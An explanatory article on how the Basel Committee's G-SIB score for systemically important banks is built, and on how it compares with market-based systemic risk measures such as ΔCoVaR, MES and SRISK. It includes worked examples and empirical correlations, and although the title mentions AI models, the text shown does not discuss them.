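# Do G-SIB Scores Track Systemic Risk? The Empirical Tests, and What They Imply for Scoring AI Models

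## How is the G-SIB score calculated, and what is it meant to measure?

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank that supervisors believe could damage the world financial system if it failed. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of them. The 2026 list has 29 banks, including JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC). A bank's place on the list depends mainly on its G-SIB score, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calculates every year from figures that the banks report. A bank with a high enough score must hold extra capital.

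### Why supervisors wanted a score, and what designation costs

The first list came out in November 2011, after the financial crisis of 2007-09. *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook that defines the score, gives the reasoning. The failure of a very large bank hurts people who never dealt with it, and the bank has no reason to count that harm (a negative externality) when it decides how much risk to take. There is also moral hazard. If lenders expect a government to rescue the bank, they watch it less closely, the bank takes more risk, and trouble becomes more likely. Taxpayers may then pay for the rescue. Because the harm crosses borders, the Committee wanted a minimum standard that every country would apply.

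The Basel Committee chose to combine several indicators, including size. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the crisis, originally used size alone, applying tougher standards to every bank holding company with $50 billion or more in assets.

Designation is expensive. The FSB, in its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), sets out what its members require of a G-SIB:

- a higher capital buffer, currently between 1% and 2.5% for the banks on the list;
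- total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), a stock of capital and debt that can bear losses if the bank fails;
- a plan for winding up the whole group, which senior regulators review;
- stricter supervision of risk management, risk data and internal controls.

The buffer consists of common equity Tier 1 capital (CET1), roughly the shareholders' own money, and supervisors express it as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by their riskiness. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 2.5% buffer is $25 billion. A US bank whose capital falls below the required level faces limits on shareholder payouts and discretionary bonuses. A bank that moves up the scale has about fourteen months to comply, until January of the year after next. A reduction takes effect immediately unless the national authority delays it.

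### The formula

The calculation starts from a sample of banks that stands in for the global banking sector. It contains the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and a few that national supervisors add. Total exposures are the Basel measure of bank size, which counts derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments along with ordinary assets. Each bank in the sample reports thirteen indicators, in euros. For each one:

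*indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)*

Multiplying by 10,000 converts a share to basis points, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures gets 300. The indicators fall into five categories. A bank's score in each category is the average of its indicator scores, and its G-SIB score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole basis point.

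The table below lists each indicator and its weight in the final score. The sample totals are for the end of 2024 and come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* web page.

| Category (20% each) | Indicator | Weight | Sample total, € trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112.3 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims outside the home country | 10% | 26.5 |
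| | Liabilities outside the home country | 10% | 21.8 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions | 6.67% | 11.3 |
| | Debts to other financial institutions | 6.67% | 11.1 |
| | Securities the bank has issued | 6.67% | 20.2 |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody (safekeeping for clients) | 6.67% | 227.9 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448.9 |
| | Underwriting of new shares and bonds | 3.33% | 9.1 |
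| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242.7 (fixed income); 250.9 (equities and other) |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated (over-the-counter) derivatives | 6.67% | 715.9 |
| | Level 3 assets (no observable market price) | 6.67% | 0.76 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4.4 |

The substitutability score is a weighted average rather than a plain one, with underwriting and trading volume each counting half as much as custody or payments. The Committee added trading volume in its 2018 revision and gave it half of underwriting's old weight. Supervisors first applied the revision to end-2021 data.

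Although the categories have equal weights, a euro can add much more to the G-SIB score under one indicator than under another. If a bank adds €10 billion of Level 3 assets and the sample totals don't change, its Level 3 score rises by about 132 basis points, which adds about 9 basis points to its G-SIB score. The same €10 billion raises its size score by less than one basis point, which adds only about 0.2 basis points to its G-SIB score. The effect through Level 3 assets is larger because the sample as a whole holds few of them, so each euro is a larger share of the total.

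The score is also relative. The sample's total exposures grew 69%, from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank whose exposures also grew 69% ended with the same size score. If every bank in the sample doubled all its business, no score would change. Scores can therefore rank banks against one another in a given year, but they cannot show whether the banking system as a whole has become more dangerous.

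In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting the results more than it had intended for banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. It capped the category at 500 basis points before averaging, so substitutability can add at most 100 points to any bank's final score.

### Two banks worked through

In 2017, the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a research body linked to the US Treasury, published *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks*. The paper lists every indicator score for the large US banks at the end of 2015. There were twelve indicators then, because trading volume had not yet been added, and the three substitutability indicators had equal weight. JPMorgan Chase had the highest score of any US bank. BNY Mellon, a much smaller bank, specializes in holding securities for other investors and settling their trades.

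| Category | JPMorgan: indicators | JPMorgan: category | BNY Mellon: indicators | BNY Mellon: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 394 | 394 | 51 | 51 |
| Interconnectedness | 363, 415, 425 | 401 | 91, 278, 50 | 140 |
| Substitutability | 1,160, 1,413, 699 | 1,091, capped at 500 | 801, 1,686, 11 | 833, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 798, 839, 489 | 709 | 17, 77, 0 | 31 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 278, 353 | 316 | 47, 112 | 80 |
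| **G-SIB score** | | **464** | | **160** |

JPMorgan's size score of 394 means it had 3.94% of the sample's €72.9 trillion of total exposures, or about €2.9 trillion. Its three substitutability indicators average 1,091, which the cap reduces to 500. The five category scores then add up to 394 + 401 + 500 + 709 + 316 = 2,320, and their average gives an overall score of 464. JPMorgan is large in every category, and a score based on size alone would have been 394, still far above the cut-off of 130.

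Substitutability contributed 100 of BNY Mellon's 160 points, even after the cap. Size contributed only 10, because the bank had about half of one per cent of the sample's exposures. The four categories other than substitutability together came to about 60 points, so without its custody and payments business the bank would have scored far too low to be on the list. PNC, an ordinary commercial bank, was slightly larger than BNY Mellon, with a size score of 53 against 51, but its overall score was 34.

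A 1985 episode recounted by the OFR suggests that a custody bank can be systemically important. An operational failure left the Bank of New York unable to pass on securities it had received as an intermediary, and the Federal Reserve had to lend it $23 billion. The bank's size had little to do with the disruption, which arose because other institutions relied on a service the bank could no longer provide.

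The OFR also pointed out that the indicators capture this kind of dependence only roughly. In 2016 JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave BNY Mellon as the only bank doing so. The OFR thought this should raise BNY Mellon's score, but it would not. The indicators measure the value of a bank's business, and none of them covers this kind of settlement separately.

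### The cut-off, the buckets and the 2026 list

A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee divides scores from 130 up into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own capital requirement, and has kept the thresholds fixed since the end of 2012. JPMorgan's score of 464 put it in bucket 4, and BNY Mellon's 160 put it in bucket 1. Both banks are still in those buckets.

The FSB released the current list on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) provides the bucket counts below, and a fuller Chinese-language report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), provides most of the names.

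| Bucket | Score | Extra CET1 capital | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530-629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430-529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330-429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230-329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130-229 | 1.0% | Sixteen banks, including BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

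The 29 banks are the same as in 2025. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Under the usual timetable, BNP Paribas must meet its higher requirement from January 2028. As in 2025, the FSB named complexity as the category that moved scores the most.

Bucket 5 is empty, but it gives a bank in bucket 4 a reason not to grow into it, because the extra capital requirement would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. If a bank did reach bucket 5, the Committee would add another bucket above it. Small changes in score can also matter lower on the scale, where moving from 229 to 230 points raises a bank's extra requirement from 1% to 1.5%.

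The OFR cites work by two Federal Reserve researchers, Passmore and von Hafften, who concluded in 2017 that a cut-off of 130 can misclassify banks and suggested 52 instead. Among the US banks in the OFR's table, the lower cut-off would have added only Northern Trust, another custody specialist, which scored 56.

Supervisors can also override the calculated result, for instance by designating a bank whose score is below the cutoff. The Committee wants this to be rare. Whoever proposes an adjustment must document it with evidence that others can verify, and a home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it.

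### Rules that may change

US banks are also scored by a second method, in which the Federal Reserve replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding (money that large lenders can withdraw quickly), and they must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. In March 2026, the Board proposed revising this second method in *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). The Basel formula divides by each year's sample totals, but the US method uses fixed coefficients from 2012 and 2013, so a bank's score rises whenever its dollar amounts do. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose 18% on the US method and fell 3% on the Basel-style one. The Board attributes the gap mainly to the fixed coefficients. It would divide most of them by 1.2 and from then on adjust them for growth in US GDP.

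The proposal would also narrow the bands, so that surcharges follow scores more closely. As a whole, it would lower the average US surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to the law firm Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). It is not yet in force. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Board expected to finish the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), but she gave no date. A day later, Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026) reported that six US banks have higher surcharges under US rules than under Basel's, and that the gap is the widest on record.

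The Basel rules could change too, though less. The Committee has consulted on using yearly averages instead of year-end figures, because some banks trim their balance sheets in December. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) describes a separate change that would raise a reporting threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion and excuse 24 banks from reporting. The threshold applies to banks outside the main sample, whose figures do not enter the sample totals, so the change should not affect the scores.

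### Impact of failure, not its probability

What is the number supposed to be a measure of? The Committee's answer is specific. It wants the score to reflect the damage that a bank's failure could do to the financial system and the wider economy, and to leave out how likely the failure is. The idea comes from ordinary lending, where

*expected loss = probability of default × loss given default*

The score is meant to measure how much the whole financial system, rather than a single lender, would lose if the bank defaulted. Researchers call this systemic loss given default.

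None of the thirteen indicators measures a bank's capital ratio, its profits or the quality of its loans. Two banks that do the same business on the same scale will get about the same score, even if one is close to insolvency. Supervisors may argue for adjusting a score because the bank's failure would do more or less harm, but not because the bank is badly run or because a country has good arrangements for winding up failed banks.

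The G-SIB score ranks banks by the damage their failure would cause, while the extra capital mainly makes failure less likely. If some banks' failures would do far more damage than others would, it makes sense to require those banks to fail less often, and supervisors need the ranking to identify them. A surcharge can therefore work perfectly without changing the bank's score. A measure that responds to a bank's chances of failing, as some based on share prices do, may also differ from the score without either being wrong.

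It is harder to say whether the score ranks banks correctly by the cost of their failure, because the Committee did not fit it to any observed losses. Instead, it gives a reason for each category. A large bank is hard to replace, and its failure would damage confidence in other banks. A bank with business in many countries is harder to wind up, and a complex one takes more time and money. Distress spreads through the contracts between financial institutions, and the clients of a dominant payments or custody bank have few alternatives. These reasons are plausible, but none of them implies a specific weight, and the Committee gave every category 20%.

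The Committee may have had no better option than to set the weights by judgment. Banks of this size seldom fail outright, and governments often step in before the full damage shows, so there is little data for estimating weights. The Committee also relied on judgment when it capped the substitutability category in 2013. It added the cap because the category was influencing the results more than the Committee had intended, so it was checking the score against its own view of how much each category should matter.

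The Committee calls its multi-indicator score relatively simple, and more robust than the available models or than methods that rely on a few indicators or on market variables. It gives no figures for that claim in the chapter, but researchers can at least partly check it against data.

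## What do CoVaR, SRISK and similar market-based measures capture?

To check the G-SIB score against data, researchers need a separate estimate of how much risk each bank poses to the financial system. Most use share prices. Investors have money at stake and try to look ahead, so if trouble at one bank would hurt others, their shares should tend to fall together. Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021), in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?*, a European Central Bank paper, add that prices are cheap to collect and available daily, while the Basel indicators are available only once a year. Share prices can't be used for banks without listed shares. Busch and colleagues had to leave out 12 banks for lack of market data, including Rabobank and Crédit Mutuel.

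Some of these market-based measures estimate the harm a bank does to the system, others estimate the harm the system does to the bank, and a few include the bank's chance of failing.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The usual starting point is value at risk (VaR), a standard measure of potential loss. If a bank's 99% daily VaR is 6%, its shares lose more than 6% on only one day in a hundred.

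Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days at or beyond the VaR, so unlike VaR, it depends on how large the worst losses are. Suppose the losses on the five worst days in a hundred are 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 13%. The 95% VaR is about 5%, and the expected shortfall is 8%. If the worst loss had been 33% instead of 13%, the VaR would still be about 5%, but the expected shortfall would be 12%.

Both numbers describe a bank in isolation. A small lender with a volatile share price can have a high VaR even if its failure would harm no other firm.

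### ΔCoVaR: the system's loss when a bank is in distress

Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, extended VaR from the single bank to the system. The "Co" stands for conditional: CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system, given that a particular bank is in a particular state. ΔCoVaR is the difference between two such figures:

*ΔCoVaR = system's VaR when the bank's loss equals its own VaR − system's VaR when the bank has its median return*

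In the simplest version, with losses as positive numbers, this comes down to a product:

*ΔCoVaR = sensitivity × (bank's VaR − bank's median loss)*

The sensitivity comes from a quantile regression. The data can be plotted with one point for each day, with the bank's loss on the horizontal axis and the system's loss on the vertical axis. An ordinary regression runs a line through the middle of the points, which gives the system's average loss for each size of loss at the bank. A 99% quantile regression runs a higher line, with only about one point in a hundred above it. It penalizes a point above the line 99 times as heavily as a point the same distance below, and picks the line with the smallest total penalty. The height of that line is the system's estimated 99% VaR for a given loss at the bank. Its slope is the sensitivity, which is how many percentage points that VaR rises when the bank's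 loss is one point larger.

Suppose the slope is 0.4 and the bank's VaR is 6 percentage points worse than its median. Then ΔCoVaR is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 percentage points. If the system's 99% VaR is 1.5% when the bank has an ordinary day, it is 3.9% when the bank has a one-in-a-hundred bad day.

A bank can therefore have a high ΔCoVaR because the market moves closely with it in bad times, or because its own bad days are very bad. Busch and colleagues separated the two effects for large banks around the world. Across banks in 2018, ΔCoVaR had a correlation of 0.79 with the co-movement part and only 0.24 with the part due to the bank's own VaR. Average ΔCoVaR jumped in 2008-09 mainly because bank shares suffered huge losses, and rose again in 2015-17 mainly because banks and the market were moving together more closely.

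The researcher also has to decide what counts as "the system". Adrian and Brunnermeier use a portfolio of listed US financial firms. Busch and colleagues use the MSCI World index, a broad index of company shares, as a stand-in for the global economy. The sample period also matters, because it limits the number of extreme observations. Adrian and Brunnermeier's longest series covers 2,209 weeks, and the worst 1% of them amounts to 22 weeks. Busch and colleagues use three years of daily returns, and the worst 1% of those amounts to only seven or eight days.

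### Dollar ΔCoVaR, and where size comes in

Nothing in the ΔCoVaR formula refers to the size of the bank. A bank worth $200 billion and a bank worth $50 billion can both have a ΔCoVaR of 2.4%. To compare institutions of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply by the market value of the bank's shares, which gives dollar ΔCoVaR:

- $200 billion × 2.4% = $4.8 billion
- $50 billion × 2.4% = $1.2 billion

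The $4.8 billion is better read as ΔCoVaR weighted by the bank's size. It is not a forecast of the system's loss, because it multiplies 2.4%, a loss on the whole system's value, by the value of one bank.

One reason to weight ΔCoVaR by size is that the total then stays the same when a bank splits into identical pieces. If the $200 billion bank becomes four identical banks worth $50 billion each, they hold the same assets and their shares rise and fall together, so when one is in distress, all four are. Each has the same ΔCoVaR as the original, 2.4%. Adrian and Brunnermeier call this the clone property and consider it desirable, since cutting a dangerous bank into identical pieces does not make the system safer. In dollars, each piece has a ΔCoVaR of $1.2 billion, and the four add up to the original $4.8 billion.

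The same reasoning applies to small lenders that have always been separate. If many of them hold similar loans and fund them in similar ways, they can bring down the system together, though the failure of any one might go unnoticed. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe such firms as systemic "as part of a herd" and want each one's ΔCoVaR to reflect this. That makes sense for measuring systemic risk in general, but it fits less well with the G-SIB score, which is meant to measure the damage from one bank's failure.

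A high ΔCoVaR also does not show that the bank causes the system's losses. Two banks with the same kind of mortgages will fall together when house prices drop, even if neither owes the other anything. Distress can also spread through contracts between banks, or through forced sales that push down the value of everyone's assets. ΔCoVaR combines all of these effects in one number. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret concede in *Systemic Risk Measures* (2025) that contagion and shared risks are very hard to tell apart in the data.

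### Marginal expected shortfall: the bank's loss when the market falls

ΔCoVaR is directional, so Adrian and Brunnermeier also define exposure ΔCoVaR, which reverses the roles and measures the increase in a bank's VaR when the system is in distress. They illustrate the difference with a venture capital firm. The firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, so its exposure ΔCoVaR is high. But most of its bad years result from its own investments and have little connection to the rest of the system, so its ordinary ΔCoVaR is low. Using exposure ΔCoVaR to find dangerous institutions would therefore flag a firm that is mainly harmed by crises in the system.

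Like exposure ΔCoVaR, marginal expected shortfall (MES) measures how a bank does when the market is in distress, but it is simpler to calculate. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) calculates it by averaging the return on the bank's shares over the market's worst 5% of days. A day when the bank collapsed but the market was calm does not count. If the bank's shares lost an average of 2.8% on the worst 50 of 1,000 trading days, its MES is 2.8%.

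The idea comes from risk management inside banks. A bank can divide its expected shortfall among its trading desks by measuring what each desk loses when the whole bank is doing badly. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues do the same for the financial system, with banks in place of desks. Each bank's contribution to the system's expected shortfall is its MES times its weight in the system, and the contributions add up to the total. A bank with 5% of the sector's market value and an MES of 2.8% contributes 0.14 percentage points. As with ΔCoVaR, size enters only through the weight.

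MES is close to a much older number. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, worked out what the measures have in common if correlation accounts for all of the dependence between a bank and the market. In that case

*MES = beta × the market's expected shortfall*

where beta is the bank's ordinary sensitivity to the market, which investors have used for decades. The market's expected shortfall is the same for every bank, so a ranking by MES is also a ranking by beta. In their US data for 2000-2010 it was about 2.5%, so an MES of 2.8% would go with a beta of about 1.1. ΔCoVaR depends on the reverse sensitivity, that of the market to the bank.

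### SRISK: the capital a bank would lack in a crisis

Neither MES nor ΔCoVaR includes a bank's debts. A bank that loses 40% of its market value may be in serious trouble unless it started with plenty of capital. *SRISK* (Brownlees and Engle, 2017) therefore combines the expected fall in the bank's share price with balance sheet figures to calculate how much capital the bank would lack after a severe market fall.

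The first step is to estimate how much the bank's shares would lose in a crisis, or long-run MES. Brownlees and Engle simulate many possible paths for the market and the bank, using a model in which volatility and correlation change from day to day. They keep the paths in which the market falls by more than 10% in a month, and average the bank's loss across them. Other studies, including Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret's, use a market fall of 40% over six months. For the six-month version, Benoit and colleagues use a shortcut from earlier work:

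*long-run MES ≈ 1 − exp(−18 × daily MES)*

A daily MES of 2.8% gives a long-run MES of about 40%.

Next comes the capital requirement. The bank should have equity worth at least a fraction *k* of its assets, and the usual choice for *k* is 8%. Write *D* for the bank's debt and *W* for the market value of its equity today. After the crisis its equity is worth *W* × (1 − long-run MES), and its assets are that amount plus *D*. The shortfall is the capital it needs minus the capital it has left, which simplifies to

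*SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − long-run MES)*

A bank with $900 billion of debt and $100 billion of equity has capital worth 10% of its assets, above the 8% requirement. If a crisis wipes out 40% of the equity, $60 billion remains, against assets of $960 billion. The requirement is then 8% of $960 billion, or $76.8 billion, so the bank is $16.8 billion short. The formula gives the same answer: 72 − 0.92 × 60 = 16.8.

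If the bank instead starts with $150 billion of equity and nothing else changes, it has $90 billion after the crisis, and the formula gives 72 − 0.92 × 90 = −10.8. The bank has $10.8 billion more than it needs, so its SRISK counts as zero. Brownlees and Engle drop such surpluses when they add up SRISK for the whole system, because one bank's spare capital is unlikely to reach another bank during a crisis. They interpret the total as roughly what a government would have to spend on a bailout.

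SRISK depends partly on size by construction. If the first bank had twice the debt and twice the equity, its SRISK would double to $33.6 billion. But a larger bank can have a lower SRISK. The bank with $150 billion of equity has an SRISK of zero, even though it has $1,050 billion of assets and the bank with $100 billion of equity has $1,000 billion. Under the Basel formula, the extra $50 billion would if anything raise its G-SIB score a little.

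The choice of *k* can affect SRISK as much as any characteristic of the bank. Money and Banking's *Brexit and systemic risk* describes a version of SRISK with a *k* of 5.5% for European institutions and 8% for others. At 5.5%, the bank with $100 billion of equity would need only $52.8 billion after the crisis. It would still have $60 billion, so its SRISK would be zero instead of $16.8 billion.

### The distress insurance premium

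Market-based measures can also use the prices of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a bank's default. The price of that insurance implies a probability of default. *Systemic Risk Contributions* (Huang, Zhou and Zhu, 2011) uses it to estimate a distress insurance premium, the hypothetical price of insuring the banking system against catastrophic losses on its debts.

The premium is based on each bank's default probability, the size of its liabilities, the share that creditors would lose in a default, and the correlations between bank stocks. A computer uses these inputs to simulate which banks default together. The premium counts only scenarios in which total losses pass a set threshold, and a bank's contribution is the part of those losses from its own liabilities. For 19 large US banks, the premium peaked at around $1.1 trillion in March 2009.

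Size was the dominant factor in each bank's contribution, but it changes slowly, so most of the month-to-month movement came from default probabilities and correlations. The premium also includes the extra return investors demand for bearing risk, so it can rise when they become more risk-averse, even if they expect no more defaults than before.

### Which way does the risk run?

Busch and colleagues sort market-based measures into three groups: the effect of a bank's distress on the system, the effect of the system's distress on a bank, and the likelihood that banks become distressed together. The table applies their grouping to the measures above.

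| Measure | Direction | Is size built in? |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | Bank to system | No |
| Dollar ΔCoVaR | Bank to system | Yes, through market value |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | System to bank | No |
| Marginal expected shortfall | System to bank | No |
| SRISK | System to bank | Yes, through debt and market value |
| Distress insurance premium | Joint distress | Yes, through liabilities |

A measure with a "No" can still be related to size. Large banks may really be more closely tied to the market. There is also a mechanical effect if the index that represents the system includes the bank itself, because a fall in a very large bank's shares directly lowers the index. In one check, Busch and colleagues used an index of all the other banks in the sample.

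The last column matters when comparing these measures with the G-SIB score, because most of the score's indicators are amounts of money that tend to be larger at larger banks. A big bank will therefore tend to rank high on both the score and dollar ΔCoVaR, even if market prices contain no special information about it. Agreement with plain ΔCoVaR would be stronger evidence, since size is not built into that measure.

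### Which measure is closest to what the score is for?

Busch and colleagues argue that ΔCoVaR comes closest to the Basel Committee's idea of impact, which excludes the probability of failure, because ΔCoVaR assumes a bank is in distress and measures what happens to the rest of the financial system.

The formula supports them, at least in a simple case. Adrian and Brunnermeier define distress as a loss that is equally unlikely for every bank, rather than a fixed loss such as 10%, which is much more likely at a risky bank than at a cautious one. If returns are normally distributed, the bank's own volatility then cancels out. For example, the bank with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a gap of 6% has a ΔCoVaR of 2.4%. A bank that is twice as volatile but has the same correlation with the system has a gap of 12% and a sensitivity of 0.2, so its ΔCoVaR is also 2.4%.

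Acharya and colleagues (2010) count this cancellation against ΔCoVaR because it means two banks with very different volatility can come out as equally systemic. They prefer to measure how each bank fares in a given crisis. They may be right about a general measure of systemic risk, but the cancellation looks more like an advantage when comparing ΔCoVaR with the G-SIB score, because the score is supposed to leave out how risky the bank is.

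ΔCoVaR is still only a loose match for the damage a bank's failure would do. In the worked example, "distress" means a 6% fall in the share price, which is far from a failure, and a failure could have disproportionately larger effects. Plain ΔCoVaR leaves out the bank's size, which surely affects the damage, and dollar ΔCoVaR simply multiplies by size. Neither version separates the harm a bank causes from the harm it suffers along with the rest of the system.

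SRISK measures the opposite direction, from a crisis in the system to a bank's capital shortfall, but there is still a serious argument for using it. A bank that runs short of capital in normal times can sell itself to a stronger competitor. If every bank is short at once, there is no buyer, and lending to the rest of the economy falls sharply. On this view, a bank that is vulnerable in a crisis also contributes to it. The 2010 paper by Acharya and colleagues formalizes this argument in a model where the best tax on a bank depends partly on how much capital it is likely to lack when the whole system is short. Brownlees and Engle also found that pre-crisis SRISK helped predict which firms would need capital from the Federal Reserve in 2007-09, even after controlling for size.

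SRISK is an awkward benchmark for the G-SIB score, though, because it falls when a bank raises capital, which is what the G-SIB surcharge requires. In the worked example, an extra $50 billion brought the bank's SRISK down to zero. If the surcharge works, the banks with the highest scores will have lower SRISK than they would have had without it. A weak relationship between the score and SRISK could therefore mean that the score picks out the wrong banks, or that it picks out the right ones and the extra capital has lowered their SRISK.

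## How closely do G-SIB scores agree with market-based measures?

How closely G-SIB scores agree with a market-based measure depends mostly on whether the measure includes bank size. The scores agree closely with measures that multiply by a bank's market value, but only weakly with plain ΔCoVaR, which leaves size out. Noise in ΔCoVaR explains some of the weak agreement, but probably not most of it.

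### Plain ΔCoVaR and the score

Busch and colleagues made the broadest comparison, matching the G-SIB scores of 73 listed banks with ΔCoVaR estimates from the same year-ends. They first converted ΔCoVaR into a score using the Basel formula, dividing each bank's ΔCoVaR by the total for the largest banks. Market turbulence that raises every bank's ΔCoVaR by the same proportion therefore leaves the scores unchanged.

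The table shows how the ΔCoVaR score correlates with the G-SIB score and its five categories.

| | All banks | Without three Chinese banks |
|---|---|---|
| **G-SIB score** | **0.24** | **0.30** |
| Size | -0.06 | 0.12 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Substitutability | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.32 | 0.34 |

These correlations are low. A correlation of 0.30 means that a straight-line relationship with the G-SIB score accounts for 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in ΔCoVaR between banks, and a correlation of 0.24 means that it accounts for 6%.

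Of the five categories, size has the weakest relationship with the market-based measures and cross-jurisdictional activity has the strongest. Cross-jurisdictional activity may rank first partly because Busch and colleagues use a world share index to represent the system, and the shares of a bank with business in many countries are likely to move with world markets.

The three banks in the last column are ICBC, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China. For most of the period, the estimated sensitivity of the world index to these banks' losses was negative. Taken literally, this means the world economy would gain if ICBC got into trouble. Busch and colleagues suspect that the result comes from the index, which leaves out companies listed in mainland China. Time zones may also contribute, since Shanghai closes before New York opens.

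A negative number makes no sense as a measure of harm, so there is a good case for dropping the three banks. However, Busch and colleagues identified them by looking for the worst fits in a regression of ΔCoVaR on size. Removing them was bound to improve the agreement with size and likely to improve the agreement with the overall score. The 0.24 comes from the method as originally designed.

### Would supervisors pick the same banks?

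For designation, a bank's position relative to the others matters more than its exact score. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, and ranges from -1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical. The rank correlation between the ΔCoVaR and G-SIB scores is 0.28 for 2014-18, or 0.22 with the three Chinese banks included.

A bank can therefore rank very differently by G-SIB score and by a market-based measure. In the 2018 comparison, which uses data from the end of 2017, JPMorgan Chase had the highest G-SIB score in the world but ranked 21st by ΔCoVaR. The Nordic bank Nordea ranked first by ΔCoVaR, and State Street, one of the smallest G-SIBs, ranked second.

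Busch and colleagues also drew up an alternative list for each year, with the same number of banks as the official list but chosen by highest ΔCoVaR. On average, 58% of the official G-SIBs were on the alternative list, or 52% with the three Chinese banks included. In 2018 the alternative list would have added four Canadian banks, PNC, US Bancorp and Capital One.

The 58% overlap should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, because even two unrelated lists will share many banks if each contains a large part of the sample. If supervisors choose 30 of 75 banks and someone else picks 30 at random, each random pick has a 40% chance of being on the official list. The expected overlap is 12 banks, and most random picks of 30 would give between 8 and 16. An overlap of 58% is about 17 banks.

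ΔCoVaR therefore agrees with G-SIB scores more than chance would predict, but the overlap is only 30% of the way from chance (40%) to full agreement (100%), or 20% with the Chinese banks included. The overlap expected by chance is probably a little above 40%, because the pool contained only banks with listed shares. Picking 28 banks at random from 65, for example, would give an average overlap of 43%.

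G-SIB scores and ΔCoVaR agree better about groups of banks than about individual banks. The G-SIBs had a higher average ΔCoVaR than the other banks in every year from 2007 to 2018.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

ΔCoVaR depends on a few very bad days, so it could be a poor estimate of something the G-SIB score tracks well. ΔCoVaR scores have a correlation of 0.62 from one year to the next, compared with 0.99 for G-SIB scores.

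Even the correlation of 0.62 overstates how stable ΔCoVaR is from year to year, because each estimate uses three years of share prices and consecutive estimates have two of those years in common. If there were no lasting differences between banks and every year of data counted equally, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.67. This benchmark is rough, because the worst days may all come from one turbulent year, which then counts for more than the others. But it suggests that many of the differences between banks' ΔCoVaR in any one year are temporary.

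Random error in a measure pulls its correlations with other measures towards zero. If the size of the error is known, a standard formula can correct for it:

*corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)*

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than random. If we use the year-to-year figures as estimates of reliability, correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.30 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.99), or 0.38. Because the data overlap, ΔCoVaR's reliability could be well below 0.62. If only a quarter of its variation is real, the corrected correlation is 0.60. It would reach 0.80 only if about 86% of the variation in ΔCoVaR were noise.

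Busch and colleagues also calculated ΔCoVaR in several other ways, two of which should reduce the noise. The results below exclude the three Chinese banks.

| Version of ΔCoVaR | Rank correlation with G-SIB score, 2014-18 | Official G-SIBs also picked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: three years of data, worst 1% of days | 0.28 | 58% |
| All past data since 2005 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Worst 5% of days | 0.32 | 62% |
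| Controls for market conditions, such as interest rates | 0.26 | 57% |
| Index of other banks instead of world shares | 0.28 | 53% |

Using all past data raises the year-to-year correlation from 0.62 to 0.96, though again mostly because consecutive estimates share nearly all their data. The rank correlation with the G-SIB score fell to 0.20, whereas the extra data should have raised it if noise were the main reason for the low agreement. But the estimates also reflect the 2008-09 crisis and some banks as they were a decade earlier, so they may be more precise but out of date.

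Using the worst 5% of days instead of the worst 1% gives five times as many extreme observations from the same period, which should also reduce noise. The rank correlation rose, but only to 0.32. In 2014 alone, the same change lowered it from 0.28 to 0.20.

Plain ΔCoVaR and the G-SIB score probably measure largely different things. Neither test gives evidence that they would agree closely if ΔCoVaR were less noisy.

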